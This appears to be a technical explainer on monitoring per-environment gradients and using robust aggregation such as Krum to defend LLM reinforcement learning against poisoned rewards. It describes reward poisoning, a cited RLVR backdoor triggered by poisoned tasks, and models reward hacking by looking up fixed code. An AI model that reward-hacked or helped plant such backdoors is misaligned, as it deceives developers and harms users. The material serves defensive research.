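# Monitoring per-environment gradients and robust aggregation as a defence against poisoned rewards

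## Environments, policy gradients and untrusted contributions

In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training a large language model, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the training run adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The tasks come from many environments, each consisting of a set of tasks and the program that scores attempts at them. Each environment produces a gradient, which is a proposed change to the model, and the run normally averages these gradients into one update.

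Averaging the gradients gives every environment some influence, including any with a poisoned reward, which someone has deliberately set to teach behaviour the developer does not want. One possible defence is to record the size and direction of each environment's gradient and combine the gradients using a rule that a minority of poisoned environments cannot steer. Researchers developed such rules, known as robust aggregation rules, for training one model across many computers, some of which may be faulty or controlled by an attacker. It is unclear whether the rules also work for reinforcement learning, partly because of how rewards are turned into changes to the model.

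### From a score to an update

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for a method that gives the model a reward only when a program verifies that its answer is correct. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits RLVR with the recent progress of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

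A training step begins with a prompt, say a maths problem or a request to fix a bug in some code. The model writes several attempts at the same prompt, which differ because it samples its words at random. A scoring program then marks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with a stored answer or by running the code's tests. The run converts the scores into advantages. An attempt's advantage is how much better it scored than some baseline, and it sets the sign and size of that attempt's push on the model. The rule that connects the two is the policy gradient:

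$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $J$ is its average reward, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an attempt. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ when given $x$. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that raises the probability of $y$ fastest. A positive advantage $A$ moves the parameters along that vector, and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

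The baseline has to come from somewhere. An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same prompt. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $j$ is

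$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token (word or piece of a word) in the attempt receives the same value.

Suppose two of the eight attempts in a group pass, with a reward of 1, and six fail, with a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25² = 1.5, which gives a variance of 0.1875 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each passing attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failing attempt has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and here the two passes contribute +3.46 and the six failures −3.46. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, the formula gives 0/0. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes the advantages zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

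Under this formula, a hostile scoring program can't change the advantages by awarding 1,000 points for a pass instead of 1, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. The squares of the eight advantages always add up to eight, unless all the scores are equal. If the program rewards the six wrong attempts instead of the two right ones, the mean becomes 0.75, the standard deviation stays at 0.433, and every advantage keeps its size but changes sign. The prompt's contribution to the update then has the same length as the honest one but points in the opposite direction.

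### Splitting the update by environment

Training runs mix very different kinds of task. In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained models to work with long documents, using 22,965 samples from nine kinds of task. Each kind counts as a separate environment because it has its own scoring rule, such as exact match for retrieving a fact, a ranking measure for ordering items by relevance, or an overlap measure for summaries.

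To separate their effects, let $v_j$ be the gradient of the log-probability of attempt $j$, averaged over its tokens. If the model makes $n_i$ attempts in environment $i$ during a step, the environment gradient is

$$g_i = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j \in i} A_j\, v_j$$

and the aggregate update, which the run multiplies by a step size and adds to the parameters, is

$$g = \sum_i w_i\, g_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{n_i}{\sum_k n_k}.$$

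Each environment's weight $w_i$ depends on how often the run samples it. Sampling the dataset of Lv and colleagues in proportion to its contents would give the exact-match tasks a weight of 0.344 and the summaries a weight of 0.005. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) sampled $M$ tasks with equal probability, giving each a weight of $1/M$, and still found that the tasks with the largest gradients dominated the average. An environment's influence therefore depends on the size of its gradient as well as its weight, so an environment with a small $w_i$ can still have a large influence.

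Under GRPO, the gradient splits exactly by environment. The mean and standard deviation come from attempts at a single prompt, so no score from one environment enters an advantage in another. GRPO also has a clipping rule that limits how far one batch can move the model, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. With one update per batch, as the derivation in *DeepSeekMath* assumes, the clipping drops out. With several updates it applies, but it also acts on the advantages. The penalty adds a term that depends on the probabilities the model and the reference copy assign to the text, not on rewards.

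So within a step, a scoring program affects the model only through the advantages of the attempts it scores. It has no hold on $v_j$, which depends on the model's parameters, the prompt and the text of the attempt. (Over many steps the influence does spread, since a changed model writes different attempts in every environment.)

The tasks, which are the other half of an environment, do affect $v_j$. The prompts, files and simulated websites shape what the model writes, and someone who picks the tasks can make an accurate scoring program reward the wrong thing. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Backdoors in RLVR* by adding 200 poisoned tasks, about 2% of the training set on average, without changing the scoring program. In the maths run of one 7-billion-parameter model, a hidden trigger then produced harmful output 67.1% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the same model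 trained on clean data. Scores on ordinary benchmarks hardly changed.

Developers have some choice in where one environment ends and the next begins. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at environment startups and AI laboratories for the research institute Epoch AI. They report that one imitation spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment commonly has only one. The algebra works for any grouping, so a developer could compute one gradient per task, per application or per supplier, but a poisoner's share of the total would look different in each case.

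### Reasons for distrust

Developers buy some of their environments from other companies. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, counted more than 35 sellers in January 2026, almost all of them seed-stage firms with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. They believed that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen such firms, and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of imitation websites. Most sellers keep their code private and supply it under exclusive contracts. According to The Information, individual teams or even individual researchers at the laboratories often make their own deals with suppliers. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), which maps this supply chain for models that act as agents, lists third-party vendors, public repositories and the environments themselves among the places where an adversary can interfere.

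People in the industry interviewed by Barber and Denain named reward hacking, rather than sabotage, as their top concern about quality. In reward hacking, the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, for example by looking up later versions of the code it is meant to fix. One laboratory researcher said that a large number of environments are useless because their cloned websites are full of bugs.

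Scoring programs also make plain mistakes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat these programs as noisy channels that reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that training continues to reward the wrongly accepted answers along with the correct ones. *DeepSeekMath* had already observed that the algorithms of its day "fully TRUST" the reward signal, and that even one carefully annotated dataset contained about 20% wrong labels. An odd gradient therefore has at least three possible causes: a bug, a loophole or an attack. Attacks are probably the rarest of these, but they are the only ones that someone may be trying to hide.

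### The Byzantine model

The aggregation rules that might help come from work on distributed training. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) considers a trusted server and $n$ worker machines that train one model together. In each round, the server sends the current parameters to all the workers. Each honest worker estimates the gradient from a random sample of data and sends back its estimate $V_i$. The server combines the vectors it receives with a function $F(V_1, \dots, V_n)$ and uses the result to update the parameters. Up to $f$ of the workers are Byzantine, which means they may send any vector. The paper assumes that these workers know $F$, see what the honest workers send, and coordinate with each other. It also assumes that the honest workers' estimates are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient.

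Under these assumptions a weighted average fails as soon as $f = 1$. Suppose $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ with non-zero weights, and the last worker wants the server to adopt some vector $U$. It sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\right)$$

and the sum comes out as $U$ exactly. With ten workers and equal weights, the attacker sends ten times $U$ minus the sum of the other nine vectors. The aggregate update in reinforcement learning is also a weighted sum, which is what makes the comparison tempting. Item by item it runs as follows.

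| Distributed training | Reinforcement learning on many environments |
|---|---|
| Worker | Environment |
| The worker's data | The environment's tasks and scoring program |
| Gradient the worker reports | Scored attempts, from which the developer computes $g_i$ |
| Server | Training run |
| Byzantine participant | Environment with a poisoned reward |
| At most $f$ of $n$ workers | An assumed limit on the number of poisoned environments |
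| Function $F$ | Weighted average, or a robust rule in its place |

The first difference between an environment and a worker in distributed training is that an environment does not report a gradient. The developer samples the attempts, collects the scores and computes every $g_i$ itself. Blanchard and colleagues note that in their setting nobody can check whether a proposed update came from a correct computation on real data. In reinforcement learning, the developer can save each prompt, attempt and score, and can rescore the same attempts with another program.

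This also rules out the attack in the proof, because a supplier cannot submit ten times $U$ minus everyone else's contribution. Its scoring program can only set the coefficients of the vectors $v_j$ of attempts the model really made, and GRPO fixes the sum of the squares of those coefficients. The supplier's tasks can influence which attempts the model makes, but the developer's own model still produces the gradient.

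Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, compare two kinds of attack on a model that participants such as hospitals train together without pooling their records. An attacker may corrupt the data on a participant's machine and let the honest software run, or may forge what the machine sends. They found that corrupting data had limited success against the robust rules, whereas forged reports did serious damage. The supplier of a poisoned environment is in the position of the attacker who corrupts data, so this finding gives a developer some reassurance. That reassurance is limited because the attacks in their experiments aimed to raise a classifier's overall error rate. A person who poisons a reward may want to change one particular behaviour and leave everything else as it was, as with the backdoor that Guo and colleagues planted.

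### What to do with an outlying gradient

A developer who tracks the gradient from each environment will eventually see one that lies far from the rest. The developer could discard it by replacing the average with a robust aggregation rule such as Krum, which keeps the vector closest to its neighbours, or a trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values for each parameter. Another option is to keep the plain average and look for poisoned rewards by other means. A compromise is to cap each environment's influence on an update and have people inspect the outliers before anyone removes them.

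These positions differ on two questions. The first is whether a poisoned reward produces an outlying gradient. The second is whether a rule that discards outliers would also discard hard but legitimate tasks, since the size of a gradient depends in part on the pass rate, the probability that the current model succeeds. Developers seek out such tasks, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a minimum pass rate of only about 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

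## How to measure each environment's contribution

To decide whether an environment's gradient is an outlier, a developer has to compare its size and direction with those of the other gradients from the same step. These measurements are easy to misread because each gradient comes from a small random sample of attempts, and because the optimizer, the algorithm that turns the aggregate update into parameter changes, rescales that update.

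### Norm, alignment and share

The size of an environment gradient is its norm, $\|g_i\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the units of the reward don't affect the norm. Dr. GRPO, a variant used in some of the experiments in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), omits this division, so an environment that scores attempts from 0 to 10 produces gradients ten times as large as it would if it scored them from 0 to 1.

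Direction only means something relative to another vector. The usual comparison is the alignment, or cosine, with the aggregate update $g$:

$$\cos(g_i, g) = \frac{\langle g_i, g\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g\|}$$

The inner product $\langle g_i, g\rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for opposite ones. A developer should also compute the cosine with the aggregate of all the other environments, known as the leave-one-out aggregate:

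$$g_{-i} = \frac{g - w_i g_i}{1 - w_i}$$

The last quantity is the environment's share of the update:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{w_i \langle g_i, g\rangle}{\|g\|^2}$$

The shares add up to one because the weighted gradients $w_i g_i$ add up to $g$, but a share can be negative or larger than one. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASTOR* that a small step along one task's gradient changes another task's objective in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients. The same reasoning applies to the whole update, so if an environment's share is negative, the update makes the model slightly worse at whatever that environment rewards.

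Suppose a model has only two parameters, and three environments with equal weights produce the gradients below. The aggregate is (1, 0.33).

| Environment | Gradient | Norm | Cosine with aggregate | Cosine with the others | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 0.95 | −0.71 | 1.2 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.1 |
| C | (−1, 0) | 1 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.3 |

A's gradient is so large that the aggregate points in nearly the same direction, even though the combined gradient of the other two environments opposes it. A has the highest cosine with the aggregate, and so looks like the most typical of the three, only because of this difference in size.

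All of these numbers can be computed from the inner products between pairs of environment gradients. With 16 environments, there are only 136 inner products, including each gradient's product with itself, so the developer can log them at every step and compute the other numbers later.

### Why an environment has to be left out of its own comparison

The distortion in A's case also occurs when no environment is unusually large. Take $n$ environments with equal weights, whose gradients all have norm $a$ and are mutually orthogonal. In the inner product of $g_i$ with the mean, only the environment's own term survives, and it equals $a^2/n$. The mean itself has norm $a/\sqrt{n}$. The cosine is therefore

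$$\frac{a^2/n}{a \cdot a/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

which is 0.25 for 16 environments and 0.5 for four. A developer might take 0.25 as a sign of weak agreement, when the environments have nothing in common and each is agreeing only with its own contribution to the mean. The leave-one-out cosine is zero, as it should be.

If orthogonal gradients differ in size, the cosine of environment $i$'s gradient with the aggregate is $w_i\|g_i\| / \sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\|g_k\|^2}$, which ranks the environments by weighted norm and does not measure whether their directions agree. Wu and colleagues recorded one maths task whose squared norm was up to 33 times that of the others. With that ratio in a mix of three equally weighted tasks with orthogonal gradients, the large task's cosine with the aggregate would be 0.97.

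Gradients from different environments may well be close to orthogonal in practice. Ding, Xiong and Yang (*Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on a mixture of maths, code, question answering and creative writing, and the cosine between the maths and question-answering gradients stayed near zero throughout. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (*SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, 2026) compared the total weight changes from separate reinforcement learning runs on different tasks. The cosines averaged about 0.00001, against roughly 0.1 or more in absolute value for supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates written answers. Because this compares whole training runs, it is only indirect evidence about single steps. However, Cai, Liang and colleagues (*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, 2026) saw frequent conflicts between maths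 and chat gradients when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on both. The normal range of cosines probably has to be measured for each run.

Chen and colleagues instead average the cosines between a task's gradient and the gradient of each of the other tasks. This gives the other tasks equal weight, whereas a few large gradients can determine the direction of the leave-one-out aggregate. Both measures can be computed from the same table of inner products, so there is little reason not to log both.

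A low cosine may also reflect differences in the prompts. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) studies models that predict several properties of molecules, and argues that gradients for two properties are comparable only if they come from the same molecules. In its controlled experiment, the gradient cosines reflected how the tasks were related steadily less well as the tasks shared fewer molecules. Two environments seldom share any prompts, so their cosine can be near zero just because they cover different subjects, even if both reward honest work.

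### Sampling noise

Let $\mu_i$ be the gradient that environment $i$ would give if the model made unlimited attempts. The run actually computes $g_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with an average of zero. If the step uses $B_i$ prompts from the environment, and $V_i$ is the variance of the gradient from a single prompt, summed over all parameters, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i\|^2 = \|\mu_i\|^2 + \frac{V_i}{B_i}.$$

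The second term arises because $\varepsilon_i$ is the average of $B_i$ independent noise vectors. Its squared norm is a sum of $B_i^2$ dot products, each divided by $B_i^2$. Products of two different vectors average to zero, and the remaining $B_i$ products have an average of $V_i$, so the expected squared norm is $V_i/B_i$. The typical length of the noise therefore falls with the square root of the number of prompts, which *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) describes as already well known. The formula counts prompts rather than attempts because, under GRPO, attempts at the same prompt share a baseline and so aren't independent.

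The noise inflates the measured gradient norm most in environments with few samples. Suppose a run draws 512 prompts per step in the same proportions as the dataset of Lv and colleagues. About 176 will be exact-match tasks and about three will be summaries. If both environments had a true squared gradient norm of 1 and a variance of 100 per prompt, their measured squared norms would average 1.57 and 34.3. The summary gradient would seem nearly five times as long as the exact-match gradient, only because the run sampled fewer summaries. Its small weight keeps it from dominating the average, but a rule that compares the unweighted vectors could easily treat it as an outlier.

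Long tasks may have the same problem. Wei and colleagues define the noise scale as the variance divided by the squared norm of the mean gradient, $\nu = V/\|\mu\|^2$. They show that an upper bound on it grows in proportion to the number of actions in an attempt, provided the reward is bounded and the true gradient doesn't shrink. They also measured higher noise scales for longer attempts, but in simulated control tasks, not language models. A web-browsing environment where each attempt takes hundreds of steps may therefore need many more prompts than a maths environment to produce an equally reliable gradient.

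Noise has the opposite effect on cosines. The noise in two environments is independent, so it leaves the expected inner product unchanged, but it inflates both norms in the denominator. Define the signal fraction of a gradient as the part of its expected squared norm that isn't noise:

$$s_i = \frac{\|\mu_i\|^2}{\|\mu_i\|^2 + V_i/B_i} = \frac{1}{1+\nu_i/B_i}$$

The cosine a developer observes is then roughly

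$$\cos(g_i, g_j) \approx \sqrt{s_i s_j}\;\cos(\mu_i, \mu_j).$$

Wei and colleagues show that the cosine between one noisy gradient and the true gradient shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{s_i}$. When both gradients are noisy, the cosine is multiplied by one such factor for each. If both signal fractions are 0.1, a true cosine of 0.8 is measured as 0.08 and one of −0.8 as −0.08, so strong agreement and strong conflict both look nearly orthogonal. Raising the signal fraction from 0.1 to 0.5 takes nine times as many prompts.

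This makes the near-zero cosines above harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues give the ordinary cosine formula, with no correction for noise, so some of the apparent orthogonality between maths and question answering could come from sampling noise.

### Correcting for noise

A developer can remove the bias without knowing the variance. The method is to split the environment's prompts at random into two halves and compute a gradient from each, $g_i^a$ and $g_i^b$. Since the noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other,

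$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle g_i^a, g_i^b\rangle = \|\mu_i\|^2.$$

The inner product of the two halves' gradients thus estimates the squared norm of the true gradient, and a quarter of $\|g_i^a - g_i^b\|^2$ estimates the noise term $V_i/B_i$. *ABC-Align* (2026) also takes inner products across two halves of a batch to get an unbiased estimate of a related quantity. All attempts at one prompt should be in the same half.

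To correct the cosine, the developer puts these estimates in the denominator:

$$\cos(\mu_i, \mu_j) \approx \frac{\langle g_i, g_j\rangle}{\sqrt{\langle g_i^a, g_i^b\rangle\,\langle g_j^a, g_j^b\rangle}}$$

In the example with signal fractions of 0.1, suppose the true squared norms are 1. The measured squared norms are then about 10 each, and the inner product is about 0.8. Dividing by the product of the measured norms, about 10, gives a cosine of 0.08, whereas dividing by the half-batch estimates, which average 1, recovers the true cosine of 0.8.

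A single step may be too noisy for this, depending on how many directions the noise spreads over. With a noise term of 9 for the full batch, the noise in each half has a squared norm of 18. If that noise were spread evenly over 10,000 directions, the half-batch product would typically be off by about 18/√10,000 = 0.18, which is tolerable for a true value of 1. If it were concentrated in 100 directions, the typical error would be 1.8. The estimate could then be negative, and the developer would have to record that the environment had no measurable signal in that step.

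Averaging over steps reduces the noise. The developer should average the inner products first and divide afterwards, since a ratio with a denominator near zero can take almost any value. The developer could also keep a running average of each environment's gradient. Chen and colleagues do this, but their formula gives the newest gradient a weight of 0.9, which lowers the variance of the noise by only 18% if the steps are independent. A weight of 0.1 would lower it by about 95%. However, a long average lags behind the current gradient, because the model changes from step to step, and a disturbance that lasts for two or three steps nearly disappears in it.

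An environment's share of the update needs no such correction. Gradient noise also moves the model, so a share computed from the raw gradients correctly describes what happened in that step. The corrected norms and cosines describe the effect the environment would have on average, which a developer needs to know when judging the environment.

### What the optimizer does afterwards

Most large training runs don't add the aggregate update to the parameters directly. Adam, the most common optimizer along with its variant AdamW, keeps two running averages for every parameter $p$: $m_p$ for the gradient and $u_p$ for its square. It changes the parameter by

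$$\Delta\theta_p = \eta\,\frac{m_p}{\sqrt{u_p} + \delta}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is a tiny constant. If every gradient in the run doubled, both $m_p$ and $\sqrt{u_p}$ would double and the step would stay the same. Wei and colleagues accordingly describe updates under AdamW as largely invariant to gradient magnitude, and compare directions instead. A large aggregate norm is therefore poor evidence that the model moved far. The relative norms of the environments still matter, because the run averages their gradients before Adam rescales the result.

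Adam also changes the gradient's direction, because it divides each parameter's gradient by a different number. Suppose the typical gradient, $\sqrt{u_p}$, is 1 for one parameter and 0.01 for another. Environment A has the gradient (1, 0) and environment B has (0, 0.05), so B's raw gradient is one-twentieth the size of A's. After Adam's division the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 5), and B's is five times the size of A's. An environment whose raw gradient looks negligible in the log can therefore still have a large effect on parameters whose gradients are usually small.

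To catch this, a developer can divide each environment gradient by the same $\sqrt{u_p} + \delta$ and recompute the norms, cosines and shares. The rescaled gradients still add up to the rescaled aggregate, so the new shares still sum to one. These shares describe only the part of the step that comes from the newest gradients, which is a tenth of $m_p$ with the usual settings. The rest comes from earlier steps.

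Training runs usually apply global clipping before Adam. If the norm of the aggregate gradient exceeds a limit, the run scales the whole vector down to that limit. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) mentions clipping as one of the standard techniques that keep gradient norms small. Clipping multiplies every environment's contribution by the same factor (0.25 for a limit of 1 and an aggregate norm of 4), so it leaves cosines and shares unchanged, including the share of a dominant environment. One very large gradient can therefore shrink the contributions of all the others in that step. The developer should log the factor and the norms before clipping, because a norm logged afterwards would never exceed the limit.

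### Differences between layers

Two gradients with the same norm can act on different parts of the model. The squared norm of a gradient is the sum of its squared norms in each layer, so in a four-layer model, gradients with layer norms of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a total norm of 2. A layer-wise profile shows the difference by listing the norm in each layer, scaled so that profiles from large and small gradients are comparable.

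Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Implicit*, measured such profiles in a 3-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text. They trained it with GRPO on eight tasks, one after another, and compared the profiles of six. The distance between profiles, defined as one minus their cosine similarity, was close to zero among the three subject areas, remote sensing, science and finance. It rose to 0.099 between finance and reading text in images, and to 0.286 between maths and operating a graphical interface. The text-reading task had the largest average norm of the six, but its gradient was spread fairly broadly over the layers, while a much larger share of the interface task's gradient was in a few layers. Logging only total norms would therefore have highlighted the text-reading task without showing how unusual the interface task was. Because the tasks came in sequence,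 some of the difference may be due to changes in the model between stages, so mixing environments in one batch would give a cleaner comparison.

Cosines can also hide differences between layers. The inner product of two gradients is the sum of their inner products in each layer, so agreement in one layer can cancel conflict in another. Ding and colleagues found that the cosine between the maths and question-answering gradients stayed near zero for the full model, while some individual attention and feed-forward modules (the two main components of each layer) consistently conflicted and others consistently agreed. In a separate run that trained on one domain after another, the maths score fell from 66.5 to 57.7 after the model was trained on question answering and creative writing.

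The output layer, which turns the model's internal representation into word probabilities, should probably have its own entry in the profile. Tomihari found that during reinforcement learning it consistently approached its final values faster than any other group of parameters.

### Computing cost

An ordinary training run never produces a separate gradient for each environment, because it processes the batch in small pieces and adds each piece's gradient to a single running total. To separate the gradients, the run has to use data from only one environment in each piece and keep a separate total for each environment. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes 28 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Sixteen environments would need 448 gigabytes, or twice that if the run stores a gradient for each half-batch.

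A developer can avoid most of this by processing one environment at a time. For each environment, the training code accumulates the gradient in a spare buffer, records the measurements and a compressed copy, adds the gradient to the total and clears the buffer. The gradients themselves take almost no extra computation. Chen and colleagues likewise collect their four task gradients from the backward passes that training already needs. They estimate the added arithmetic at less than 0.001% of the total. This estimate excludes memory and communication between machines. Cai and colleagues, whose gradient surgery method also needs separate gradients, report negligible overhead when the model is split across many processors. A developer can also measure only periodically, as Ding and colleagues did with domain gradients.

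The compressed copy makes it possible to compare environments after the buffer has been cleared. Chen and colleagues sum the gradient of each parameter block along all but its last dimension, which shortens the full gradient about a thousandfold, to roughly a million numbers. Over 480 comparisons, the cosine computed from the compressed gradients had the same sign as the exact cosine 92.3% of the time, with an average error of 0.041. That is accurate enough for deciding how often to sample each task, which is their purpose, but it is less reassuring for a monitor, because the error is about half the 0.08 reading in the example above. Summing also loses any pattern whose positive and negative entries cancel.

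Random projection has a more predictable error. It multiplies a gradient with $d$ entries by a matrix $R$ with $k$ rows, where $k$ is much smaller than $d$ and the entries of $R$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/k$. For two gradients $x$ and $y$, each row $r$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r\cdot x)(r\cdot y)\right] = \frac{\langle x, y\rangle}{k}$$

because the products of different entries of $r$ average zero. Adding up the $k$ rows gives $\mathbb{E}\,\langle Rx, Ry\rangle = \langle x, y\rangle$, so the projection preserves inner products on average, and with them lengths and angles. The errors of the rows are independent and partly cancel. For nearly orthogonal vectors, the typical error in the cosine is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, however large $d$ is. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma is the formal version of this result.

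With $k$ = 10,000, each compressed gradient takes 40 kilobytes and the typical error is 0.01, so a measured cosine of 0.08 would stand out clearly. Detecting a cosine of 0.00001, like those Zhu and colleagues found between weight changes, would require about 10 billion rows, which is more than the number of parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model. But the difference between 0.00001 and zero matters little for monitoring.

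Projecting a full gradient of 7 billion parameters with a 10,000-row matrix takes 70 trillion multiplications, so it helps to shorten the gradient first. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, do this for gradients of single attempts. They pick the five layers in which the model's internal representation changes most, attach low-rank adapters to them and project only the adapters' gradients. A low-rank adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a full weight matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 has 65,536 entries instead of 16.8 million. With the usual starting values, the adapter's gradient is the full matrix's gradient multiplied by a small random matrix, so the adapter already acts as a random projection.

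Wang and colleagues report that selecting layers made their method 3.6 times faster than using all parameters and also improved detection. This shortcut is riskier for monitoring environments, because the monitor would miss anything that happens in the layers left out, and Liu and colleagues' profiles suggest that different tasks concentrate their gradients in different parts of the model. It would be safer to record the norm of every layer, which takes little compute, and use the selected layers only for the cosines.

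### A monitoring procedure

1. Decide what counts as one environment and generate one random projection. Use the same projection for every environment and every step, since vectors from different projections aren't comparable.
2. At each step, group the attempts by environment and split each environment's prompts at random into two halves.
3. Compute the gradient of one half at a time. Record its norm in each layer, project it, add the full gradient to the running total and clear the buffer. To get readings that reflect Adam, divide the gradient by Adam's denominators, taken from the previous step, and project that version as well. The division has to come before the projection.
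4. Calculate the inner products between all the projected halves. Average the halves of each environment to get its $g_i$, and compute its raw norm and its share of the update.
5. Replace each environment's squared norm with the inner product of its two halves, and compute the corrected norm and the leave-one-out cosine from the revised table.
6. Log these readings with the number of prompts behind them, the pass rate and the clipping factor. Average the inner products over a window of steps before dividing, and keep the single-step values so that short disturbances stay visible.
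7. Compare each environment with its own history as well as with the others. When a reading changes sharply, check first whether the number of prompts fell in the same step, and save the attempts and scores so that someone can examine them.

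## The case for discarding outlying gradients

The argument for replacing the average comes from distributed training, where anyone who can send one arbitrary gradient can make any weighted average come out as they want. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the server needs a rule that isn't a weighted sum. The conference version of their paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), lists software bugs and biased local data alongside attackers as possible causes of failure. A developer who buys environments faces a similar mixture of accidents and sabotage, and a rule that limits the influence of any outlying gradient works without anyone having to find out what caused it.

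A bad gradient doesn't have to be extreme to do harm. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits at random among a set of machines. On 5% of the machines they replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$, so that a 0 became a 9. These machines computed their gradients correctly from the false labels, and the gradients had moderate values. With plain averaging, the trained classifier's accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 88.0% when all the labels were correct. Taking the median of each parameter's gradient values instead of the mean raised accuracy to 87.2%. A poisoned reward likewise leaves the computation of the gradient unchanged. The result favours changing the aggregation rule over removing suspicious gradients by hand, since a moderate gradient may never look suspicious.

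### Krum

Suppose a model has two parameters, and five honest environments produce the gradients (1, 0), (1.1, 0.1), (0.9, −0.1), (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), which average (1, 0). A sixth environment has a crudely poisoned reward and produces (−8, 0). The average of all six is (−0.5, 0), so the update moves the first parameter the wrong way.

An obvious repair, using the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others, works against one bad gradient, but Blanchard and colleagues show that two can defeat it. Suppose poisoned gradients of (−65, 0) and (−10, 0) join the five honest ones. The first is there only to move the mean of all seven to (−10, 0), exactly where the second lies. The sum of squared distances to a set of points is smallest at their mean, so the rule picks the second poisoned gradient.

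The server could instead examine every group of $n-f$ gradients, where $f$ is the number of bad ones it should tolerate, and keep the most compact group. Distant gradients can't distort this choice, but with 100 gradients and $f = 10$ the server would have to compare about 17 trillion groups.

Krum combines the two ideas. It scores each gradient by its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours only, and outputs the gradient with the lowest score:

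$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \|g_i - g_j\|^2, \qquad \mathrm{Krum}(g_1,\dots,g_n) = g_{i^*}, \quad i^* = \arg\min_i s(i)$$

In the example with six gradients and $f = 1$, Krum scores each gradient on its three nearest neighbours. For (1, 0), the squared distances are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04, which sum to a score of 0.08. The other honest gradients score 0.12 or 0.16 and the poisoned one scores 241, so Krum outputs (1, 0). It also outputs (1, 0) in the example with two colluding gradients and $f = 2$, where the gradient at (−10, 0) scores 361.

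Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so it scores each gradient by its distance to more than $f$ neighbours. At most $f-1$ of a bad gradient's neighbours can also be bad, so at least two are honest, and the bad gradient can get a low score only if it is close to them.

Choosing a gradient takes $O(n^2(d + \log n))$ time for $d$ parameters, mostly to compute the distances between pairs. A developer who already monitors the environments can get these distances with little extra computation, because $\|g_i - g_j\|^2 = \|g_i\|^2 + \|g_j\|^2 - 2\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$ and the monitor logs all three inner products. The update still requires the full chosen gradient, so the developer has to store every gradient or recompute the chosen one.

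Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum's output has, on average, a positive inner product with the true gradient $\mu$. The proof requires the honest gradients to be independent draws from one distribution with little noise. If $V/B$ is the variance of the noise in each gradient, the condition is

$$\eta^2\,\frac{V}{B} < \|\mu\|^2, \qquad \eta^2 = 2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right).$$

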